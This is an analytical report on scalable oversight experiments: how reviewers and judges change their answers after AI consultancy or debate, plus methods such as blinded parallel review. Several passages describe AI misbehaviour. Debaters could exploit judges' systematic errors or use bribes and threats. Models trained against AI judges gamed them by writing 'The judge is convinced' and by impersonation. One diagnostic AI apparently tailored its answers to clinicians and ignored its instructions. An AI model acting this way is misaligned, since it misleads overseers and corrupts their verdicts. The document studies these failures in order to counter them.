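On average, people moved toward the model's answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. From a starting point of 50%, the first shift would take someone to 82% and the second to 69%. So they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but wrong answers still misled them. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model every time.

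The model's recorded answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of them. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. In another 20, the model had argued for the correct answer, despite having given the wrong one when the researchers tested it. The 0.80 figure therefore includes some conversations in which the model did not argue for the wrong answer, and probably understates how far people move when the model keeps arguing for its wrong answer. Catching contradictions may be a poor long-term strategy, because it won't work on a model that is consistently wrong.

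Half the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before they began their conversation.

| | No prepared arguments | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The arguments made people more reluctant to follow the model but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy clearly improved on the questions the model got wrong, without a comparable drop on the others.

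The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the truth, was nonetheless significantly worse in the group that saw both arguments. This group was right about as often as the other but less sure of the model's answers, and being sure of those answers improves the score on a set of questions where the model is right 75% of the time. A review team that chose its procedures by Brier score alone could therefore reward deference. The groups' ranking might well reverse on items where the AI is wrong more often.

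### Did people move too far?

After the conversations, the typical probability people gave the model's answer was 81%, up from 53%. Recchia and colleagues don't compare this rise with what the model's reliability would justify, but we can do so using Bayes' rule. An adviser that is right 75% of the time justifies a log-odds shift of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, which would raise 53% to 77%. The actual shift averaged 1.33, so people went about four percentage points too far if the model's track record was all they had to go on.

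That is weak evidence of excessive trust. The 81% is an average taken in log-odds and converted back into a probability, which exaggerates the effect of very confident answers. For example, a perfectly calibrated reviewer might give the model's answer 99% on half the questions and 51% on the other half. The plain average is 75%, as it should be, but averaging in log-odds gives 91%. Participants also saw the content of the conversations, which could justify a larger shift than the track record alone, and they had not been told the 75% figure.

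A rational reviewer who knew only the model's track record would move 1.10 toward its answer whether it was right or wrong, because they couldn't tell the two cases apart. Participants moved 0.80 toward wrong answers. That shift is improper by the truth test, but it is smaller than the rational reviewer's, so the conversations seem to have helped somewhat.

### Twenty minutes of online research

The second experiment gave reviewers a better chance. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had already done well enough on a miniature version of the task, and paid most of them over $800 to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on much the same subjects as before. For each question, participants set a slider to show their initial probability, read GPT-4's written answer and reasoning, and set the slider again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without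 using other AI, and set the slider a final time. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions, and participants again knew only that it was right most of the time. Half of the participants also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

The guidance didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. People who had the guidance moved less toward GPT-4's right answers and just as far toward its wrong ones. Experts who reviewed the guidance for questions GPT-4 had got wrong judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

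Among people without the guidance, log-odds on the correct answer rose by 1.17 between the first and last slider settings, and about 0.77 of that came during the research. But confidence in GPT-4's answer also rose during the research when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues show this rise in a graph without giving a figure for it. The total shift toward wrong answers, from reading and research together, can be worked out from other results they report. Let c be the average shift toward GPT-4's answer when it was right and w the average shift when it was wrong. Any movement toward a wrong answer is movement away from the correct one, so:

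0.75c − 0.25w = 1.17

c − w = 0.72

This gives a w of about 1.25, enough to raise someone's confidence in a wrong answer from 50% to 78%. The same calculation for the group with guidance gives almost the same result. The margin of error is around half a unit, so the estimate can't establish that people moved further than the 1.10 that GPT-4's track record would justify.

The rise during the research is more informative than the total, because evidence that a reviewer interprets correctly should, on average, lower their confidence in a wrong answer. Here their confidence rose, including among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

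Participants' written explanations suggest why. Many looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing, and took this as confirmation. One wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence that an answer is right if the search would probably have found one had it existed. A non-expert with 20 minutes and mediocre leads can't assume their search was that reliable on a point of evidence law.

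Recchia and colleagues plausibly attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. The web pages people found may themselves have been misleading, in which case someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer would also have grown more confident in the wrong option. Ten people answered the questions using web search alone, but they were not part of the randomised comparison. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, though their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points against 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. This is what one would expect if seeing the answers pulled both strong and weak participants toward GPT-4's own score of 75%. Still, ten people are too few to settle it, and Recchia and colleagues caution that expert reviewers or easier questions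 might give different results.

### Reviewers who already know the answer

Bowman and colleagues had reported in 2022 that people chatting with a language model did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that skilled questioning was part of the reason. But Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on the questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants in the original experiment did best when they sent no messages.

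This suggests that people answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a reviewer knows 40 of 100 two-option answers and would have to guess the rest, while the model gets 70% right in both groups. Each would score 70 alone. A reviewer who answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60 would score 82. But if the model improves to get all of those 40 right too, it will score 82 without the reviewer.

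Message counts are indirect evidence, because harder questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent from the other half of the data, which concerned long stories that participants had no time to read in full, but nobody could have known those answers beforehand, so the strategy would have been useless. It was also absent from Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, for which they deliberately picked questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer.

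Recording reviewers' first answers makes it possible to check whether a combined score is high because they were confident and right from the start. If so, the score gives little evidence of how they would handle a persuasive wrong answer on something they don't know. Before-and-after results are therefore more informative when researchers report them separately for items on which the reviewer was initially unsure.

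### Committing first can change the result

Several recent experiments have tested whether making people answer first alters how they treat the AI's output.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, which Yan marked against an expert panel's choices. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and then answered again, while another saw the recommendation before answering. Half the recommendations contained a deliberate error. On those, the group that answered first had 1.9 times the odds of getting both the plan and the reason right, compared with the group that saw the recommendation first, and 60% lower odds of copying the bad recommendation in full. When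 the recommendation was sound, their odds of being right were 18% lower. That difference may be due to chance, but the confidence interval runs from 40% lower to 13% higher, so a substantial reduction is also possible.

If the same applies to people who check AI outputs, before-and-after experiments understate how easily a bad output would sway someone who reads it before forming a judgment. Recchia and colleagues' figures for wrong answers would then be too low.

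Committing to an answer first doesn't always make people better at judging when the AI is right, though. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports that people reading medical images who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. They followed the AI less when they decided first and saw its answer only if it contradicted theirs, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, so there was little to gain from resisting it.

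In one experiment, committing first had the opposite effect. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two famous brain-teasers with tempting wrong answers. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 48.8% right, while those who first tried the puzzles alone got 66.7% right and used ChatGPT about twice as much. Participants had to click to get help, and after struggling with a puzzle they may have decided they needed it. Yan's participants received a recommendation regardless. ChatGPT's prepared responses were always correct, so the experiment can't show whether trying first would have protected anyone from a bad one.

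People's confidence in their first answer seems to matter too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looks at 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident people had been, the less likely they were to switch (odds ratio 0.58), even after allowing for whether they and the AI were right. The analysis was exploratory and included only 27 people. Its result can be consistent with Kovach and colleagues' finding that people revise most when an AI contradicts a strong belief, because someone who drops from 95% to 60% has made a large revision without switching.

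The reviewer's first answer may also influence the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI assistance for medical diagnosis, one group of clinicians gave their own assessment before the AI gave a second opinion. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's assessment, but the transcripts suggested that it hadn't done so. An AI that adapts its answer to the reviewer's will disagree less often, so fewer verdicts will change even though the reviewer is no harder to sway. Hiding the first answer from the AI prevents this.

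A reviewer's first answer may also be influenced by the AI. Reviewers who know a model well can often guess its answer, and Recchia and colleagues point out that this may bias them before they see any output. In their example, a person judging whether a powerful model's claims about its own alignment are true knows in advance what those claims will be, and may be inclined to believe them because the model has been right about so much else.

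### What caused the second answer to differ

A reviewer who answers the same question twice may change their mind with no AI involved. They have had longer to think, and being asked again may make them suspect their first answer was wrong. Extreme first answers also tend to be followed by milder ones because some of them were careless. To measure these effects, a study needs another group that answers twice with nothing new in between. Yan's third group did this, working through the same scenarios without an AI and reviewing their first answers before giving final ones.

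Neither of Recchia and colleagues' experiments had such a group, so some of the movement toward right answers may have come from further thought. Further thought is a less likely explanation for the movement toward wrong answers, because it should normally lead people away from them unless the question misleads people and models alike. The 0.80 shift toward GPT-3.5's mistakes is therefore fairly good evidence that exposure to the model changed people's answers.

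Learning that a usually reliable system has chosen option A is a reason to favour A, whatever arguments the system gives. A shift towards the system's answer therefore isn't evidence that its arguments moved the reviewer. In the first experiment, the verdict alone would have warranted a shift of 1.10, and the actual average shift was 1.33. The extra slider setting in the second experiment separates the effect of reading GPT-4's answer from that of the research, but it can't separate the effects of GPT-4's verdict and reasoning, which arrived together.

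To isolate the argument, researchers need a randomly chosen group that sees only the verdict:

effect of the argument = average shift with verdict and argument − average shift with verdict alone

If the result is large on wrong answers, the argument is misleading people. If it is near zero while the total shift is large, people are deferring to the AI's reputation, so making its arguments more honest would barely change their verdicts.

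## Judges' beliefs before and after a debate between AIs

A reviewer who hears from one AI can defer to its reputation. A judge in a debate can't, because the two AIs defend opposing answers, and a good track record doesn't favour either of them. If the judge's answer changes, something in the exchange probably changed it, unless the judge simply had second thoughts. (Recchia and colleagues' prepared arguments for both answers are a simpler version of the same idea, as is a debate-style display in Jain and colleagues' rater study.)

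The experimenters also know which debater is defending the correct answer, so they can count separately how many judges a debate corrected and how many it misled.

### Counting changes of mind in both directions

A judge who answers before and after a debate ends up in one of four cells:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | kept a right answer | abandoned a right answer |
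| Wrong before | corrected a wrong answer | kept a wrong answer |

By the truth test, the improper shifts are the right answers that judges abandoned. Overall accuracy hides them:

change in accuracy = (answers corrected − answers abandoned) / number of judges

If judges' accuracy rises by five percentage points after a debate, the debate could have corrected 5 judges in 100 and misled none, or corrected 30 and misled 25. A debate that misleads a quarter of its judges is a poor basis for oversight, regardless of how average accuracy changes.

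Accuracy can also change when judges switch answers at random. Suppose the judges start with accuracy p, and a share s of them switch whether or not they were right:

accuracy after random switching = p + s × (1 − 2p)

When judges choose between two answers, random switching raises their accuracy if fewer than half were right before the debate and lowers it if more than half were. In the second case, a debate that leaves accuracy unchanged may still have helped.

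### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general claims, such as that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The researchers call those who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size so that beliefs could shift in either direction. Participants then picked one of the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Each person judged only one item.

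The 507 participants were divided among five experiments. In the main debate experiment, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) answered correctly before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did so after it. Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer, and four abandoned a right one.

In the consultancy experiment, the number of people with the right answer fell from 41 of 80 (51.3%) to 39 (48.8%), as 16 people corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one. In total, 34 of the 80 changed their answers after hearing from a single consultant, compared with 23 of 92 in the debates. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 in consultancy even though accuracy had not improved, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in debate.

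Both groups of judges corrected about a third of their wrong answers after debate (13 of 36 for erroneous judges and 6 of 18 for grounded judges). Accuracy rose more among erroneous judges, from 20.0% to 44.4%, than among grounded judges, from 61.7% to 70.2%, but erroneous judges had twice as many wrong answers to correct.

### Testing the sixteen-point gain

The judges began at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the gain might come from random switching. If the 25% who switched had done so at random, the formula gives a final accuracy of 45.7%, so random switching would account for about 4 of the 16 points.

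Judges who began with the wrong answer switched 35% of the time, and those who began with the right answer switched 11% of the time. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than 1% of such experiments. That figure isn't corrected for the paper's many comparisons. Carro and colleagues did correct for them in their own test, which gave a p-value of 0.028. But their test compares the 19 switches to the right answer with the 4 switches away from it, and doesn't adjust for more judges having begun wrong than right.

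The debates moved people in the right direction, but the final judgments don't establish that people who have read a debate do better than chance. They were correct in 53 of 92 cases (p is about 0.18 against chance), with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 67%.

In two of the other experiments, participants also read a debate and answered again on their own before discussing it in a group. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 people in the other. Across all three samples, accuracy among the 324 participants rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people correcting a wrong answer and 25 abandoning a right one. The final accuracy is clearly above chance, and because the initial accuracy was so close to 50%, random switching would have changed it almost not at all. The pooled gain of ten points is probably a better estimate than the gain of sixteen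 points in the remaining sample.

The 89 people who answered a question about a related claim after the debate scored 58.4%, about the same as the 57.6% in the main experiment. Carro and colleagues take this similarity as evidence that the benefit carried over, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 13.3 points worse to 15.0 points better, so the benefit could have largely disappeared. A changed answer also can't be counted as a reversal, because the second question was different.

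Across the main debate experiment and the human discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those in which the judge's stated confidence was at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the judgments. A review team might accept confident verdicts and send the others for further checks. This would be unwise after a consultancy, where confidence rose by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly.

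### Debates about claims people already had views on

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a topic on which many people have strong feelings. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims were true or false in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o as the debater or consultant. The AIs could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask questions between rounds.

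| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The researchers conclude that debate helped mainstream judges most, emphasising that final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges, but only 4.7 points higher for sceptics, a difference that was not statistically significant. The advantages differ because consultancy hurt mainstream judges and, if anything, helped sceptics.

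Much of the harm to mainstream judges came from consultants who argued against a judge's correct answer. In those sessions, mainstream judges abandoned their answer 60.5% of the time and sceptics 39.1%. Perhaps sceptics, who distrust official advice, also distrust a confident chatbot.

Judges showed some ability to tell good arguments from bad. When the consultant contradicted their first answer, they switched in 74.7% of sessions if the consultant was right and in 50.7% if it was wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, relative AI reliance was about 75% and relative self-reliance was about 49%. Judges also abandoned a right answer in 10.4% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for that answer, so people sometimes change their minds for reasons that have little to do with persuasion.

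The percentages published for both experiments are detailed enough to calculate the number of reversals in each direction. The last column shows the results of the random-switching formula.

| | Right before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Right after | If switching were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro, debate | 41.3% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 57.6% | 45.7% |
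| Carro, consultancy | 51.3% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| Rahman, debate | 63.2% | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 70.1% | 56.3% |
| Rahman, consultancy | 61.4% | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) | 60.0% | 53.0% |

Consultancy corrected judges' wrong answers about as often as debate did. Debate did better almost entirely because judges kept more of their right answers. Judges abandoned right answers four times as often in consultancy as in debate in Carro and colleagues' experiments, and twice as often in Rahman and colleagues'. The main benefit of a second AI seems to be that it stops the first from talking judges out of correct beliefs.

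Rahman and colleagues' consultancies also look better in the last column. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points, but it would have fallen by about 8 if people had switched as often without regard to the truth.

Neither experiment had a group that answered twice without hearing from an AI, so some judges may have corrected their answers just because they reconsidered them. Rahman and colleagues' 896 sessions came from only 68 people, which makes them weaker evidence than 896 independent judgments.

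### What earlier experiments found

In the first successful debate experiments with human judges, the debates were about texts the judges could not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate comprehension questions about a story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In both studies, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer. Judges also agreed more with stronger consultants, which is a problem because the assigned answer was wrong half the time.

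Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage. This suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding evidence. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic with AI judges and found smaller gains.

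Khan and colleagues' human judges made 161 mistakes in 953 judgments, and the researchers also read through the debates that judges got wrong. Most of the mistakes in debates happened because the debater with the correct answer argued poorly, often by choosing poor quotations. In consultancies, mistakes most often happened because the judge failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. A wrong verdict after a debate therefore does not always mean that the dishonest side manipulated the judge.

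Michael and colleagues found that judges often ended debates too early, sometimes immediately after changing their minds, which left the other side no chance to respond to whatever had swayed them. This pattern is easy to look for in any review tool that records when people change their verdict.

### The order of the arguments

The format of a debate can also mislead the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings of models.

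The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether favoring the second speaker made the judge less accurate. The preference may have been reasonable. The second speaker could read and attack the other side's argument in every round, and the first speaker couldn't reply to the closing speech, so the second speaker may have made the better case.

Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments avoid this problem because the debaters argued simultaneously and the order of their arguments was then swapped. Small open-source judges strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. The wording was identical in both orders, so order alone caused the difference, which makes it an improper shift by the cause test. Order had no significant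 effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

These judges were all AIs, and they leaned in opposite directions in the two formats, so it is hard to predict which way people would lean. A review team can find out which way its own reviewers lean by randomising the order for them.

### Debaters that learn the judge's weaknesses

The debaters in both human experiments followed a prompt and had not been trained against the people judging them. If developers use debate for training, the AIs will be rewarded for whatever wins, and judges' systematic errors will help them win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) suggests that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or use bribes and threats, which only need to be believable to work.

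According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. Random errors are less dangerous because they average out over many judgments, whereas a debater can learn to exploit a mistake that judges make consistently.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why debate can fail even when people rarely make errors. In theoretical versions of debate, the AIs break a large question into smaller ones, and people answer only some of these. Even if people get 99% of ordinary questions right, trained debaters may lead the argument toward strange questions that fall mostly within the other 1%.

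The post proposes giving the opposing debater, Bob, a limited power to overrule the human judge. Bob picks a set R of questions and may replace the human's answer to any of them, provided that the set is small:

probability that a question x drawn from μ is in R ≤ ε

Here μ is a distribution of questions, and ε is the share of those questions that people might get wrong. The first debater, Alice, can then win only with an argument that would hold up whichever questions made up that share.

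The post notes that the rule depends on which questions μ covers, and that people may be reliable on ordinary questions but not on those that trained debaters choose. One commenter asks how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to check people against. Another suspects that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few questions that matter to Alice's claim and defeat her even when she is right.

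Models have already exploited AI judges this way in experiments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model provides the ratings. Models that trained alone against an AI judge learned tricks such as impersonation and writing "The judge is convinced" in their answers. Training with an opponent reduced this exploitation. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the first debater answer its critic partly made up for this.

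*Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that generating ten candidate speeches and keeping the best one raised accuracy by 20–40%, but also produced judge hacking in certain cases. Judge hacking may therefore not require full training. Before-and-after results from prompted debaters may understate how many right answers people would abandon when facing trained debaters.

### Whether a jury would help

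The proposed defence is a jury of diverse judges, since a trick that works on one person may fail on another. Carro and colleagues tested a simple version by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

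This gain of 19 points is larger than the 13 points by which the same people improved individually, but part of the difference is arithmetic. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability:

p² × (3 − 2p)

Voting pushes accuracy away from 50% in either direction. If individuals are right 46% of the time, their vote is right 44% of the time, and if they are right 59% of the time, their vote is right 63% of the time. Voting therefore made accuracy before the debate look worse and accuracy after it look better. When people discussed the debate instead of just voting, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

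The formula also assumes that judges make errors independently, but similar judges tend to make the same errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and found that the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best jury of three 89.61%. A jury of three judges as accurate as the best single judge, with independent errors, would have been wrong about 3% of the time. The actual jury was wrong more than 10% of the time because its members shared most of their mistakes.

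In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 25.8% of cases and switched to a correct one in 17.7%. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a correct answer in 18.7% of cases and switched to a correct one in 25.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. It did not help single-model panels, and requiring a consensus made them significantly worse.

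Diversity therefore seems to matter more than the number of judges, but the mixed panels varied both the models and their personas, so it isn't clear which helped. None of the juries faced debaters trained to fool them, which is the threat Voudouris and colleagues proposed juries to counter. A debater that can't exploit one judge's bias might look for a weakness that most of the jury shares.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

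Testing people is slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI judges. If AI judges' beliefs shifted as people's do, a developer could test every new form of argument on AI judges before testing it on people.

Accuracy comparisons don't settle whether AI judges change their minds as people do. Khan and colleagues found that people were more accurate than AI judges under every protocol. Rahman and colleagues found that people were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, standard AI judges 69.8%, and AI judges with personas matching the human participants 78.5%. Two judges can also reach the same final accuracy while changing their minds in different cases.

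Carro and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison. AI judges already knew most of the answers (Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before any debate), so the researchers told some of them to hold the mistaken general belief. The table compares these AI judges with people who really held it.

| Judges with a mistaken general belief | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
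| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

The judgments of people and two of the models moved substantially toward the truth, while GPT-5.2's moved substantially away from it. A developer who had tested only on GPT-5.2 would have concluded that the debates entrench false beliefs.

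The instruction may explain much of this. The models had to answer from an assigned perspective but revise it if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons, so a model that sticks to the false belief may just be following the first half of the instruction. But Claude Sonnet 4 also differed from people when it had no assigned belief. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after the debates, although this drop was not quite statistically significant.

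Human judges became more confident after a debate, and their confidence somewhat predicted whether they were right. Claude Sonnet 4, as a judge, became less confident, and when it had a false belief to defend, it was less confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A rule for trusting confident verdicts would therefore select the wrong cases if it were tuned on such a judge.

AI judges can also respond to a critic in ways that would be hard to see from their verdicts. Elasky and colleagues had one AI propose a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second AI, the critic, agree or disagree with it, and a weaker AI judge the result. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, reducing the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked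 far less of the work when there was a critic, summarising the disagreement as if it were testimony.

People may well respond as the AI judges did, but these experiments had no human judges. AI judges can help find possible problems, such as a sensitivity to order or a tendency to stop checking. To estimate how often a problem would mislead people, researchers would need to show people the same debates and count how often they abandon a right answer.

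## Comparing reviewers who saw the AI's output with reviewers who did not

Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's output can change how they treat that output, and it adds work to every item. A blinded parallel review avoids both problems. A second reviewer judges some of the same items without seeing the AI's judgment or argument, and the team compares the two sets of decisions.

### Running a blinded parallel review

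1. Draw a random sample from the items that reviewers handle in their ordinary work. If managers pick the items, they will tend to pick ones that already look suspicious.
2. Store the AI's verdict on every item in the sample, including the items where reviewers won't see it.
3. Assign reviewers at random to an aided group or a blinded group. Remove the AI's verdict, score and explanation from the blinded group's screens, along with anything that gives them away, such as highlighted passages or a queue sorted by the AI's confidence.
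4. Keep the two groups from discussing the items until both have finished.
5. Compare the groups' decisions, separately for items the AI recommended accepting and items it recommended rejecting.
6. Send the disagreements to a third reviewer, who doesn't know what the AI recommended or which group gave which verdict. Mix in some items on which the groups agreed.

The third reviewer also needs to see the outputs on which the groups agree, because both groups can make the same mistake. In the invented example of 100 outputs, the AI's arguments raised acceptances from 60 to 72 of the 80 right outputs and from 8 to 13 of the 20 wrong ones. If the arguments only turned rejections into acceptances, the groups would disagree on 17 outputs, and a perfect third reviewer would side with the aided group on 12 and the blinded group on 5. But both groups would also have accepted the same 8 wrong outputs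 and rejected the same 8 right ones, and a third reviewer who saw only the disagreements would miss those 16 mistakes.

Two blinded reviewers will also disagree with each other, so the number of disagreements doesn't measure the AI's influence. The cases where only one reviewer agrees with the AI are more informative. If the AI's output has no effect, that reviewer should be the aided one about as often as the blinded one.

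### When the item is itself an argument

A team can easily hide a score that sits next to an essay, but blinding is harder when reviewers must judge the AI's own argument, because they have to read it. The team can still hide whatever surrounds the argument, such as the AI's stated confidence, another AI's approval or a label saying who wrote it. For a piece of code, the team can hide the AI's summary of what the code does and how the AI tested it.

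Measuring the effect of the AI's argument itself requires blinded reviewers to answer the underlying question themselves. If an AI has written a memo on whether a contract allows early termination, the blinded reviewers read the contract but not the memo. This can be much harder, and some of the difference between the groups will come from useful information in the memo.

One compromise is to give both groups the quotations and sources the AI used, but show its reasoning and verdict only to the aided group. (Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study included a display with just the evidence.) The comparison then isolates the effect of the reasoning and verdict, but it can't show whether the AI chose evidence one-sidedly, because both groups see the same selection. To check that, someone has to gather evidence for the blinded group without the AI.

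### Annotators who saw a model's suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) compared people working with and without AI assistance on a task with no single right answer. They recruited 410 crowdworkers, who made over 7,000 annotations. Participants read excerpts from recorded group conversations and ticked the themes each one mentioned. The main set was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "Employers" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Each person worked in only one condition. In each condition, five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

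One group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels, the first as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the second as the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third as labels already highlighted on the form.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels chosen by at least 3 of 5 people | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels chosen by at least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
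| GPT-4's labels chosen by all 5 | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Telling people that the tags came from an AI made little difference. Majority votes can exaggerate a change in individual behaviour, but the first three rows imply that a single annotator chose one of GPT-4's labels between 30% and 54% of the time unaided, and between 65% and 78% of the time with suggestions. So the suggestions moved individuals, though probably by less than the 40-odd points by which they moved the majority.

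The text suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. Unaided annotators found "Basing decisions on data" in only 4 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives for decisions about vaccination. Annotators who saw the suggestions found it in 19, which tied it for second place.

Annotators who saw the suggestions were slower than those who didn't, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions. But they felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task and the community better. On simple questions that tested whether people had understood the task, 11.6% of answers were wrong, with no significant difference between conditions. Schroeder and colleagues take this as basic reassurance that the suggestions did not stop people from thinking. The reassurance is limited because they chose questions on which nearly all annotators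 had agreed in a trial run, so someone could answer these correctly and still accept a dubious label on a harder excerpt.

This does not show that the suggestions led people into error. With 20 labels to consider for each excerpt, people working without suggestions may well have overlooked themes that the suggestions included. The unaided majority is also an unreliable standard, because agreement among annotators in the trial run was only low to medium. The labels from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, a second model in the study, matched each other more closely than either set matched the unaided majority's. Both models may have found themes that people missed, or both may have applied the labels in a way that most people would reject. Finding out which would take a third reviewer with a good claim to know what the labels mean.

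### Reference labels that repeat the model's mistakes

Organisations often use reviewers' past decisions as an answer key for measuring a model's accuracy. If the reviewers saw that model's suggestions, the answer key will be biased towards the model.

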